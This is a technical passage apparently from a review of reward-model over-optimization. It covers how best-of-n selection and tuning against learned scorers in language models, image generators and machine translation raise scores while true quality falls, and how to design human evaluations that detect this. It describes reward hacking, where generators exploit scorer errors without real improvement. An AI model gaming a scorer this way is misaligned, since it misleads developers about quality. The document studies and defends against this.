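In over-optimization, the reward model's score keeps rising with stronger selection or more tuning, while quality rises at first and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used each smaller model to select among a language model's answers or to tune the language model, and tracked how the large reward model rated the results.

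For best-of-n, the rating R followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base generator, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the scorer's errors erode it. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the base generator's level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this form from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Measured in draws, the decline is slow. If quality peaks at 60 draws, the formula doesn't bring it back to the level of a single draw until nearly 700,000.

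Larger scorers and more data gave better results, while scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of the amount of data. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve from best-of-n and used far more divergence, but the two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted quality against the scorer's rating. This suggests that the two methods exploit similar errors.

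In the normal model from earlier sections, more draws always help, so it can't produce such a peak. Gao and colleagues conclude from the decline that another kind of error must be involved. They used a language model from the same family as the scorers in place of human judges, so the peak may fall at a different point with people.

### Why a small divergence is not a guarantee

Best-of-n can move a generator's output only a limited distance from the base. By the best-of-n formula given earlier, an output that scores higher than a share u of the generator's outputs becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among the winners, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). Among the winners, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

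log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.4 nats for ten draws and 5.2 for 512, where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. It overstates the divergence when the generator is likely to produce the same output more than once. If the generator has only two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the scorer chooses from. The formula is close for long answers, where any exact wording is very improbable.

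Because divergence is an average over all outputs, a rare exploit may add little to it. Raising a failure from 2% to 18% of outputs requires a divergence of only 0.26 nats if nothing else changes, less than a fifth of the bound for best-of-10. Gao and colleagues warn that small, well-targeted changes can greatly alter a generator's behaviour while keeping the divergence small. A large divergence can also be harmless. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount but still ranks them all correctly.

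Best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely, which is a more useful limit for rare exploits. An exploit that appears in one draw in a million will appear in at most 64 winners in a million under best-of-64. Selection becomes dangerous when n approaches one over the exploit's base rate, which is 50 for an exploit that appears in 2% of draws. Tuning has no such limit, so it can make a one-in-a-million exploit common enough for selection to pick it on most prompts.

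Theoretical work also describes worst cases. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs one in which best-of-n loses whenever a bad, overrated output is among the draws. The expected loss grows at least in proportion to the scorer's typical error times √n, until it levels off. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider tuning with a divergence penalty. If the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overrating is not especially rare, some tuned generators get arbitrarily high scores but are no more useful than the base. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they caution that future ones might not.

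### Stopping before quality falls

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of reward hacking by a threshold beyond which stronger selection keeps raising the score and the divergence while true quality falls. The threshold is three draws in the last column of the worked example. The paper also describes cases where quality improves throughout, declines from the start, or falls before it recovers.

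Their remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the threshold:

1. Collect a set of outputs with the scorer's score and a trusted rating for each.
2. Replace each score with its percentile.
3. Calculate the expected trusted rating for different values of n, and find where extra draws stop helping.

HedgeTune can also keep n fixed and weaken the selection. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, this is equivalent to drawing a single response, and when λ is very large, it is effectively ordinary best-of-n.

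In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made true quality fall as the score rose among the top-scoring answers. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were roughly 50 or more draws. In another experiment, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were corrupted. When quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, tuning n or λ kept it at the peak, but when the scorer was wrong throughout, the best setting was no selection.

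The method needs trusted ratings across the whole range of scores, including outputs that the scorer would normally discard. The second experiment took these from a larger reward model, so it doesn't show how many human ratings a developer would need.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

A scorer can be accurate on average and still be unreliable on the highest-scoring outputs, which are the ones selected. With 64 draws, nearly half the winners come from the top 1% of the generator's score distribution. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% affects at most 1% of the selected outputs with ten draws, but up to 63% with 1,000. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes checking the highest-scoring outputs directly. Its measure, tail excess, is the average correctness of those outputs minus the average correctness of all outputs.

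They also prove that, as n grows, quality under best-of-n can't change direction more times than quality does as score rank rises. This is a safer statement than the theorem of Khalaf and colleagues, which allows at most one turning point. If the bottom half of the ranking and everything from the 90th to the 99.99th percentile are bad, and the rest is good, quality rises, falls and rises again as n grows, so a search for a single peak could stop in the wrong place.

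At large n, the quality of the selected output depends on how often the scorer makes extreme errors. If its errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, more draws keep improving quality. With somewhat heavier tails, quality levels off, and with very heavy tails, it eventually falls back to that of a single draw. If errors vary most among bad outputs, even normally distributed errors can make the selected output worse than a single draw.

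Gui and colleagues tested the audit on public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks (65 combinations), with 32 answers per prompt. The top eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all in code generation. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B did best with two draws and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others made results worse from the second draw onwards, including the largest, Nemotron-340B, which lost 7.6 points.

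The researchers then used half of each dataset to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limits raised correctness by 9.2 points over best-of-32, and a form of soft best-of-n did equally well. Tail excess predicted very well where a limit would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good. Unlike ranking accuracy, the audit also shows which values of n are unsafe. The other 59 combinations suggest that selection rarely concentrates failures on tasks like these with up to 32 draws, but they can't show what would happen with 500.

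*Best-of-Tails* (2026) tries to do without trusted ratings. For each prompt, it estimates the shape of the upper tail from the scores alone and adjusts how cautiously it selects outputs. Gui and colleagues did not have the data to test this method, but a simpler measure of the spread of top scores did worse than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help. The scores alone don't show whether a very high-scoring output is unusually good or an exploit.

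### Penalties for unfamiliar outputs

Pessimistic selection lowers a candidate's score when there is reason to doubt it. Yu and colleagues used it in the experiment described earlier, where a reward model's picks in grade-school mathematics improved and then got worse. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the language model's ordinary answers. The network does this poorly on unfamiliar answers, and the size of its error is the penalty. Training the network requires prompts but no human ratings.

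Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning problems | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The network was trained only on grade-school mathematics, yet the penalty helped on all three tests. On the two harder tests, it worked better without the reward model's ranking.

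One problem was to find the difference between two people's amounts of laundry. The answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 set out its steps neatly but halved the wrong person's amount. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, a short correct answer rose from 976th to first. The prompts required a particular format for the final answer and the penalty favours familiar formats, so some of the gain may come from formatting.

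Pessimism is less promising when the generator has already learned to exploit its scorer. The exploits are then part of its ordinary output, so a network trained on that output would not register them as unusual. Training the network on the base generator's answers instead might avoid this, but it could also penalize real improvements for being new.

Cautious selection can also give worse results when the scorer is good. Wachi and colleagues tested a method that limits how strongly selection can favour any answer. With Skywork as the scorer, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. Sriraman and Block prove that their form of regularized selection achieves the best possible win rate and does not decline as n grows, but that an earlier form can do arbitrarily worse.

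### Bad translations with high scores

Professional translators caught failures of this kind in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021). A translation model produced 1,000 random German versions of each English sentence. A quality estimator, which scores a translation by looking at the source sentence but not at a human translation, then picked one. The researchers tried two estimators, COMET-QE-20 and COMET-QE-21, and had the translators rate the chosen versions from 0 to 6.

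| Method | COMET-QE-20 score | COMET-QE-21 score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Picked by COMET-QE-20 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Picked by COMET-QE-21 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

Beam search looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model. Minimum Bayes risk picks the candidate that agrees most with the other candidates, as measured by a learned metric.

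Human raters put both estimators' picks below beam search output. Freitag and colleagues found crucial errors among the picks, and some translations unrelated to the source sentence. Yet each estimator gave its own picks the highest scores by a wide margin and also scored the other's picks above beam search, so checking one estimator with the other would not have exposed these problems.

They suggest that the problem comes partly from the quality of the candidates. Some of the 1,000 random samples were very bad, and an estimator that scores each sample separately can go wrong by overrating just one of them. Minimum Bayes risk has some protection, because a translation unrelated to the source will also differ from the other candidates. But the protection fails if too many candidates are poor. With a smaller translation model, minimum Bayes risk was rated 3.55, against 4.31 for beam search.

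Nobody rated single random samples, so the experiment can't show whether the estimators' picks were worse than unselected translations. The estimators may have removed many bad translations while promoting a few terrible ones. The raters were also well placed to notice bad translations, because they were professionals who could see the source text. Someone who read only the German might have given high marks to fluent text that had little to do with the source.

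### What judges can detect, and how to find the rest

Judges can catch a failure in selected outputs if they know enough to recognize it and it is common enough to appear in their sample. If 2% of the selected outputs have a flaw, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one flawed output. But a judge who doesn't check the arithmetic will miss a mistake like the one in the laundry answer, however often it appears.

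Even perfect judges can't tell from selected outputs alone what the scorer removed. A failure rate of 2.4% under best-of-10 could come from the generator in the worked example, which fails in 20% of single draws, or from one that fails in 2.4% of single draws, paired with a scorer whose scores are unrelated to failure. Likewise, an 18% rate could mean that selection concentrated an exploit present in 2% of single draws, or that the generator fails in 18% of single draws and the scores are unrelated to failure.

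Having judges also rate one random draw per prompt, mixed in with the winners and unlabelled, would distinguish these cases. The judges should record the kind of failure they see, because a drop in one kind can offset a rise in another and leave the total unchanged. Selection hides the kinds of failure that are rarer among the winners than among the random draws, and concentrates those that are more common.

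Rejected outputs help to show what the filter removes, but they can't replace the random draws. They exclude the outputs that the reward model scored highest, so they underrepresent the failures it rewards. A useful sample would include rejected outputs with very high scores as well as random ones, because the high-scoring outputs came closest to being selected, and outputs like them would often be selected if the developer sampled again.

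The most informative check is to judge every candidate for a small number of prompts. With 50 prompts and 64 candidates each, 3,200 judgments show how best-of-n would have performed at every n up to 64. If K candidates are ranked from worst to best by score, the one in position j has the highest score in a random subset of n with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the judges' verdicts with these weights shows whether failures keep falling as n grows or start to rise. The same verdicts can also test another scorer without new judgments, as Wachi and colleagues did when they replaced Beaver with Skywork. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 draws will probably be missing from all 3,200 candidates, so a developer who plans to use hundreds of draws per prompt needs larger pools, with the judging focused on the highest-scoring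 candidates.

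## How independent the judges must be of the scorer

Selecting the output a scorer rates highest also selects for whatever the scorer overrates. Judges who overrate the same things will report an improvement that isn't there. The table lists possible judges, from least to most independent of the scorer.

| Judge | Errors it can share with the scorer that did the selecting |
|---|---|
| The same scorer | All of them, including lucky scores for particular outputs |
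| A related scorer | Blind spots that come from similar training data or design |
| A language model used as a judge | A bias towards fluent text, long answers or the style of its own model family |
| People who follow the scorer's labelling guidelines | The priorities in the guidelines, and mistakes that the original labellers also made |
| New people with their own criteria | Mistakes that people in general make, such as trusting fluent text they can't check |

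The order is approximate. If a language model did the selecting, another copy of it is as close a judge as there can be.

The normal model from earlier sections gives an idea of how much closeness matters. Let ρ be the correlation between the scorer's ratings and the judge's ratings of one generator's outputs for the same prompt. Selecting the best of n raises the judge's average rating, in standard deviations, by

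ρ × mₙ,

where mₙ is again the expected maximum of n normal draws. If the two sets of ratings are connected only through quality, ρ is the scorer's correlation with quality times the judge's. Anything above that product is shared error. Suppose that the scorer and the judge each have a correlation of 0.37 with quality, the estimate for ImageReward.

| Judge | ρ | Rise in the judge's rating under best-of-64 |
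|---|---|---|
| The same scorer | 1 | 2.34 |
| A related scorer with many shared errors (invented value) | 0.70 | 1.64 |
| A scorer with unrelated errors | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Quality rises by 0.87 standard deviations in every row. If the scorer's ratings had nothing to do with quality, the judge in the last row would show no gain on average, but the related scorer would still show one. Judges therefore don't have to be very accurate, since more comparisons can make up for random error, though not for errors the judges share with the scorer.

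### CLIP guidance in GLIDE

Nichol and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared two ways of steering GLIDE towards a caption. Classifier-free guidance, which Parti also uses, needs no scorer. CLIP guidance adjusts the image at each denoising step to raise its CLIP score.

Strengthening CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than strengthening the other kind of guidance did. The researchers suspected it was producing adversarial examples, images that score well with CLIP without fitting their captions any better, so they asked people to compare the images. The table gives Elo ratings from those comparisons, with each method at the strength people had liked best.

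| Guidance | Caption match | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| None | −106.2 | −88.6 |

By these ratings, classifier-free guidance should beat CLIP guidance 62% of the time on caption match, which CLIP is supposed to measure, and 71% of the time on photorealism. CLIP guidance should still beat no guidance on caption match 69% of the time. The CLIP score correctly showed that guidance improved caption match, but it ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

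Different CLIP models guided and scored the images. OpenAI trained the guiding model on noisy, low-resolution images, and only half of its main training data came from the original CLIP's dataset. But both models learned the same task from overlapping data, which was apparently enough for one to make the same mistakes as the other.

Guidance is a harder test than best-of-n because it can push an image towards something the generator would almost never produce by itself, whereas best-of-n only selects from the images the generator produces.

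### ImageReward's scores for selected images

Xu and colleagues published the numbers needed to make the same comparison for best-of-64. They reported the average ImageReward score of each set of images alongside the human win rates from their appendix test.

| Images | Average ImageReward score | Human win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.11 | – |
| HPS's picks | 0.63 | 67.24% |
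| PickScore's picks | 0.70 | 72.16% |
| ImageReward's picks | 1.34 | 73.33% |
| Generator tuned against ImageReward | 0.61 | 58.38% |

By the scores, ImageReward's picks improved on the base model twice as much as PickScore's did. Human judges found a difference of about one point, well within the margin of error. Across comparisons with all rivals, ImageReward's picks won 676 times and PickScore's 620, so ImageReward's may be a little better, but not nearly twice as good.

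The scores also indicate how closely ImageReward and PickScore are related. ImageReward's picks raised the ImageReward score by 1.23, and PickScore's picks raised it by 0.60. In the normal model, the ratio of those gains, 0.49, is the correlation between the two scorers on this generator's images. If quality were all they had in common, the correlation would be about 0.28, even after allowing for noise in people's judgments. So PickScore would probably still overstate the gain from ImageReward's picks, even though it was trained on choices made by online users rather than by ImageReward's paid annotators. This is a rough estimate, and part of the excess correlation may come from preferences that are reflected in both online users' choices and ImageReward's scores but that the annotators in this test did not share.

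The results for tuning are less consistent. The generator tuned against ImageReward scored about as high as HPS's picks, but people chose its images less often, as we would expect if tuning had exploited the scorer's errors. On the difficult benchmark prompts, though, the generator tuned against PickScore got a slightly higher ImageReward score (0.49) than the one tuned against ImageReward (0.48), while people ranked the ImageReward-tuned generator higher (58.67% to 55.09%).

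### Judges who learned the scorer's guidelines

The people in that test were not fully independent of the scorer either. They probably followed the ranking rules that Xu and colleagues had written for ImageReward's training labels. Under those rules, fidelity and harmlessness usually count for more than a match with the prompt, and a less toxic image beats a better-matching one. The researchers also tested applicants for the annotation work and turned away those who agreed too little with them and with the other annotators.

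ImageReward learned these preferences well enough to agree with individual annotators on 65.3% of image pairs, the same rate at which the annotators agreed with one another.

Judges like these follow the same instructions as the scorer, although they don't share its failures, such as misreading a prompt. If the prompt asks for three birds and the scorer keeps a beautiful picture of two, a judge who has learned to rank fidelity above matching the prompt may approve it, while an illustrator who needs three birds would not. A win with these judges shows that the images are better by the developer's guidelines. Testing whether users will like them requires people who haven't seen the guidelines.

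The shared guidelines don't seem to have mattered much in this case. They should have favoured ImageReward's picks over PickScore's, but the lead was only about one point.

### Other metrics overrate selected translations too

Machine translation has the most detailed evidence on related scorers, because its researchers have dozens of automatic metrics and have long checked them against human judgments. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested the common assumption that a developer can select outputs with one metric and safely evaluate them with another.

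Gemini 1.0 Pro produced 128 translations of each source text, and a single metric selected one. Some metrics rated each translation against the source, and others used minimum Bayes risk, which favours the candidate most similar to the rest. The baseline was a single translation produced by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word or word fragment at every step. The table shows the results for one selector, MetricX-QE, averaged over 14 language pairs.

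| Evaluation metric | Greedy | MetricX-QE's picks |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

The selector's own score improved most, followed by the score from MetricX, a close relative of the selector. The selected translations also scored higher than greedy decoding on XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL, which belong to another family of neural metrics. They did not score higher on COMET22, on BLEURT, or on chrF, which only counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference.

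Kovacs and colleagues then had people mark the errors in translations of 400 texts for each of six language pairs, with the same rater marking every version of a text. Selecting with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, and the raters found the translations selected with MetricX-QE worse. In four combinations of metric and language pair, the raters found the selected translations significantly worse, although other neural metrics scored them significantly better.

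The kinds of error help explain this. On Chinese user reviews translated into English, selection by MetricX cut the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one case, a seller wrote that an item had not shipped yet and could go out in the afternoon, but selection by MetricX and by XCOMET-XXL both produced a fluent English sentence saying the item was out of stock. Minimum Bayes risk with MetricX does not use the source text, so a fluent mistake can be selected if enough of the other candidates contain it.

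This contradicts earlier human evaluations, including the 2021 one described in the previous section, in which minimum Bayes risk beat beam search. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the generators have changed. Older systems produced clumsy translations, so a metric that favoured fluency helped. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters rated them above the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. There was less fluency to gain, so the metrics' mistakes about accuracy mattered more.

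### Choosing with many metrics at once

Kovacs and colleagues' remedy is to let several metrics choose together:

1. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 (worst).
2. The ranks for each candidate are averaged across metrics.
3. The candidate with the lowest average wins.

For the seller's message, CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 gave the out-of-stock version poor scores, and the ensemble of all metrics chose an accurate translation. The ensemble that people rated highest combined neural metrics with string-matching ones like chrF. They rated its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding overall, and the best of any method on five of the six language pairs.

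But selecting outputs with an ensemble of metrics makes evaluation harder, because every metric in the ensemble has influenced the output and can no longer serve as an outside check. A developer who selects with all the good metrics has only human judges left for an independent evaluation. An ensemble also helps only to the extent that its metrics make different mistakes, so five metrics that miss the same errors are little better than one.

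### When people do see a gain

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) separated selection from evaluation more carefully than most. They generated translations with five sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 and selected among them using only the quality estimator KIWI22, which they excluded from the evaluation. They evaluated the translations with six other metrics and, for English to Japanese, with four bilingual annotators who rated 50 text segments from 0 to 100.

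| Parameters | Single draw | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The gains are large, unlike those in Kovacs and colleagues' study, but the baselines differ. Tan and colleagues compared selected translations with random samples, which are often worse than greedy ones. The gain also shrinks from 17 to 23 points for the two smallest models to about 5 for the largest, in line with the idea that good generators leave a selector less to fix. (Fifty segments is a small sample, as the lower score of the 7-billion model's single draws suggests.)

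Here the metrics most independent of the scorer were the least reliable. BLEU and chrF++, which count overlaps with a reference translation, never rated a small model with selection above a larger one without it, although the annotators often did. An evaluator can be independent of the scorer and still be too crude to detect a real improvement.

For Icelandic, by contrast, the neural metrics rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, while BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model but the largest. Tan and colleagues looked at the translations and found severe mixing of languages, including stray Chinese, which neither the selector nor the other neural metrics had detected. Separating the selector from the evaluators couldn't prevent this because all the neural metrics were weak in Icelandic.

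Their English–Chinese results also compare selection with tuning against a similar scorer. Selecting the best of 1,024 translations from the 7-billion-parameter model raised its XCOMET score from 73.6 to 79.1 and left BLEU almost unchanged, at 35.4. Tuning a model of the same size with the estimator KIWI-XL as its reward raised XCOMET to 78.0 but cut BLEU from 35.2 to 27.8. The tuned model may have learned to score higher on neural metrics without translating better, or it may phrase things differently from the references. Tan and colleagues report no human ratings for it, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

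### Measuring metric interference

Pombal and colleagues examined individual translations to find where such disagreements come from. They generated 20 candidates per text with the translation model Tower-v2 and chose one by minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET. For about a third of the English–Chinese translations, the COMET score was higher than with greedy decoding but the chrF score was lower. For most of the others, the two metrics changed in the same direction. An average score can therefore improve while a large minority of outputs get worse by another metric.

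Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in nearly the same way, though less strongly. The two metrics correlate at 0.75 on individual translations. Pombal and colleagues also found the distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings, so chrF alone does not explain it.

Interference through training data was milder. Small models were trained on 80,000 examples that different metrics had chosen from a pool of 10 million. Each metric tended to score the model trained on its own choices more favourably, but most metrics, including the string-matching ones, showed an improvement from filtering. This fits the idea that a metric's scores are distorted more when it picks the outputs directly than when it only picks the training examples. The experiment didn't test tuning with the metric as a reward.

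A correction called MINTADJUST uses a statistical model to predict COMET's score from the scores of other metrics. The model is trained on translations that no metric had selected, and its prediction replaces COMET's score for selected translations. On a measure of agreement with human rankings of systems, where 1 is perfect, the correction scored 0.828, the same as COMET without it. For comparisons with other high-quality systems, it scored 0.685, against 0.678 for COMET and about 0.65 for the other neural metrics. Switching to another single metric would thus have been slightly worse than keeping COMET, which had selected the translations.

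### How the WMT competitions rank such systems

WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, runs a competition in which teams translate the same new texts. Its organizers have to rank systems that use selection alongside systems that don't. Pombal and colleagues recount that in 2024, a version of Tower-v2 that selected with COMET came first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

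The WMT25 organizers publish automatic rankings early and let human ratings overrule them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking may favour systems that rerank their outputs. The ranking averages five scores, three from trained metrics and two from language models acting as judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A). The organizers included the language models partly to reduce the bias towards reranking, but found that some teams had used the same judging method as a reward model.

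Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) published the human ratings in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably lower than the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and won 14 language pairs.

| Language pair and scorer | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
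|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic, CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| Egyptian Arabic, XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic, Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Czech, CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| Czech, XCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| Czech, GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Czech, Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 |

All translations were from English. Both language models scored Gemini higher, as people did overall, though Command A scored the two systems almost equally for Czech. MetricX, the third trained metric, agreed with the other two. Trained metrics made up three of the five scores, so the average counted their shared ranking three times. The pattern looks like metric interference, though trained metrics could also overrate a system that had never used them.

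Human ratings don't fully remove the problem, because the organizers can't afford to have people rate every entry. Thirty-six teams took part in 2025. For each language pair, the organizers used automatic scores to choose which systems people would rate, typically 18, and the automatic rank became the official result for the rest. A system that scores well on the metrics can take the place of one that people would have preferred.

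### Language models as selectors and judges

Language models did better than trained metrics in those two cases, but that advantage may not last if developers also use language models to select outputs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition entry that was selected this way. The team generated eight translations with Gemini 3.5 Flash and eight with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared them in pairs, in both orders, and the team submitted the translation with the best record.

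They chose Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge after a test on human-rated translations from 2025. Each text had eight translations, so a random guess would pick the best one 12.5% of the time. Trained metrics picked it 11% to 18% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked it 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian. Some of the 2025 systems had been tuned with such metrics or had used them to rerank their outputs, which may be one reason the metrics did so badly.

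However, the test used other systems' translations, whereas in the competition Gemini chose between its own and GPT-5.4's. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which language models favoured outputs from their own family. Wu and colleagues don't report checking for this bias. They could have done so cheaply by having GPT-5.4 repeat the comparisons between the two families, since it was about as accurate as Gemini in their test.

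If another copy of Gemini evaluated the result, the same scorer would be both selecting and judging. A different language model would be better, but how much better depends on how many errors the two share. Pombal and colleagues have some evidence on this from Chinese–English translation, using two smaller models built for evaluation, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore.

| Selection by | Prometheus 2 score | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
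|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |

Higher is better in every column. The translations each model picked scored much higher with that model and slightly higher with the other, while both translation metrics, COMET and chrF, fell. Either the two models share some errors, or the translations improved slightly in a way that both models' scores reflect and the metrics do not. Without human ratings, we can't tell which explanation is right.

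The WMT organizers still plan for people to make the final judgments. *Findings of the WMT26 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, which *Pearmut* (2026) lists as forthcoming, is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

### What human judging leaves open

Using human judges prevents a scorer from confirming its own choices. Their ratings show whether the selected outputs are better, but not why. In Tan and colleagues' test, annotators with no connection to the selector gave the 3-billion-parameter model 62.2 points with selection and the 14-billion-parameter model 60.2 without it. Yet the smaller model is clearly the weaker translator, since it scored only 45.7 without selection. If the first system had been a tuned model and the second its base, the same ratings would have looked like a success for training.

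A study can credit training with an improvement only if it treats both models the same and uses judges who don't share the scorer's errors. If a developer compares one output per prompt from each model but rates them with the scorer used for tuning, reward hacking can still look like improvement.

Judges can share a scorer's errors even if they have never heard of it, because the scorer learned from people. If labellers tend to reward confident, fluent answers, the scorer will too, and new judges may well do the same. The task judges are given can matter more than where they come from. Kovacs and colleagues' raters had to mark each error in a translation, so they caught fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. Readers who saw only the English and picked the version they preferred would probably have chosen the translations the metric scored higher.

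## What a comparison must report to separate training from selection

Even judges who share none of the reward model's errors can't tell from an output whether training or selection made it better, so developers have to design the comparison to separate the two. In the full design, people judge four conditions on the same prompts: the base model and the tuned model, each with a single sample and with best-of-n selection.

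### The full design

Before collecting judgments, the developers fix both generators, their sampling settings, the scorers and the values of n. They then choose prompts that were not used to fit the scorers, tune the generators or choose among their versions. A scorer may be unusually accurate on prompts it was trained on, and selection would then improve outputs more in the test than it does for users.

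For each prompt, the developers draw a pool of outputs, perhaps 64, from each generator. They take one at random as the single draw, and a scorer picks the best of 4, 16 or all 64. The comparison needs results for several values of n, the number of outputs the scorer chooses from, because a tuned generator can lead at n = 1 and trail at n = 64.

At least one of the scorers used to select outputs should have had no role in training. Selecting with the in-house scorer shows what a product built around it would deliver, but it tends to favor any outputs that exploit the scorer's flaws in ways the generator learned during tuning. An outside scorer may reject those outputs, which would hide the problem, so the developers also need results from single outputs sampled without selection.

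Judges see the outputs in random order without knowing which condition produced them, and ideally they have never seen the scorer's labelling guidelines. The developers also record the draws, scorer calls, and time or money each condition uses per delivered output. They record the resources used for training separately.

### Four win rates against one reference

In this invented example, judges compare outputs from each condition with outputs from the same reference model. The last column converts each win rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In the Bradley–Terry model, this is the difference in strength between a system and the reference model, so subtracting one system's log-odds from another's gives the difference in strength between those two.

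| Condition | Win rate against the reference | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base, single draw | 50% | 0 |
| Tuned, single draw | 58% | 0.323 |
| Base, best-of-n | 70% | 0.847 |
| Tuned, best-of-n | 72% | 0.944 |

The training effect is 0.32 without selection and 0.10 with it, so the interaction is −0.23. A study that compared the tuned generator with selection to the base generator without it would find a difference of 0.94. If the developers credited all of that to training, they would report about three times the training effect measured without selection and almost ten times the effect measured with it.

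There is no single correct way to divide the 0.94 between training and selection. If training is added first, it accounts for 0.32 and selection for 0.62. If selection is added first, it accounts for 0.85 and training for 0.10. Reporting all four conditions lets readers see both divisions.

The sign of the interaction between training and selection can also depend on the scale. Suppose training raised the win rate from 50% to 60% without selection and from 85% to 90% with it. Selection would shrink the gain from training from 10 to 5 percentage points but increase it from 0.41 to 0.46 in log-odds, so the interaction would be negative on the first scale and positive on the second. Developers should choose the scale before they see the results.

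Separating training from selection also takes more judgments than most studies collect. With 400 independent comparisons per condition, the first example gives a training effect of 0.32 ± 0.28 without selection and 0.10 ± 0.31 with it. The difference between these effects, the interaction, is −0.23 ± 0.41, which could easily be zero. Detecting the training effect without selection with 80% probability would take about 600 comparisons per condition, and detecting the interaction with the same probability would take about 2,700.

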